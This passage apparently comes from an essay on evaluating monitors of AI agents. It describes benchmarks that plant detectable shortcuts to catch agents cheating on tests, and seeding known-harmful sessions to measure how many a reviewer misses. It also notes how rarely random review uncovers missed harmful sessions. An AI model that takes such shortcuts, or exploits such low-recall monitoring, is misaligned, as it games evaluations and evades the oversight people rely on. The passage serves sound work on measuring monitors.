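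Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. His solution is to build shortcuts into test tasks in a way that lets software detect when an agent takes one.

The same idea could help a company measure its first reviewer. The company could add sessions that it already knows are harmful and count how many the reviewer lets through. Uber did something similar with an internal attack exercise and a re-creation of a known attack through a support ticket. ADR detected both, but two tests are far too few to estimate its recall. Reading a random sample of the sessions the reviewer dismissed would reveal very little, because so few of them are harmful. In the original example, the monitor misses about three harmful sessions a day among roughly 9,900 that it doesn't flag. A person who spent more than 12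 hours a day reading 50 of these would find a harmful one about once every two months.
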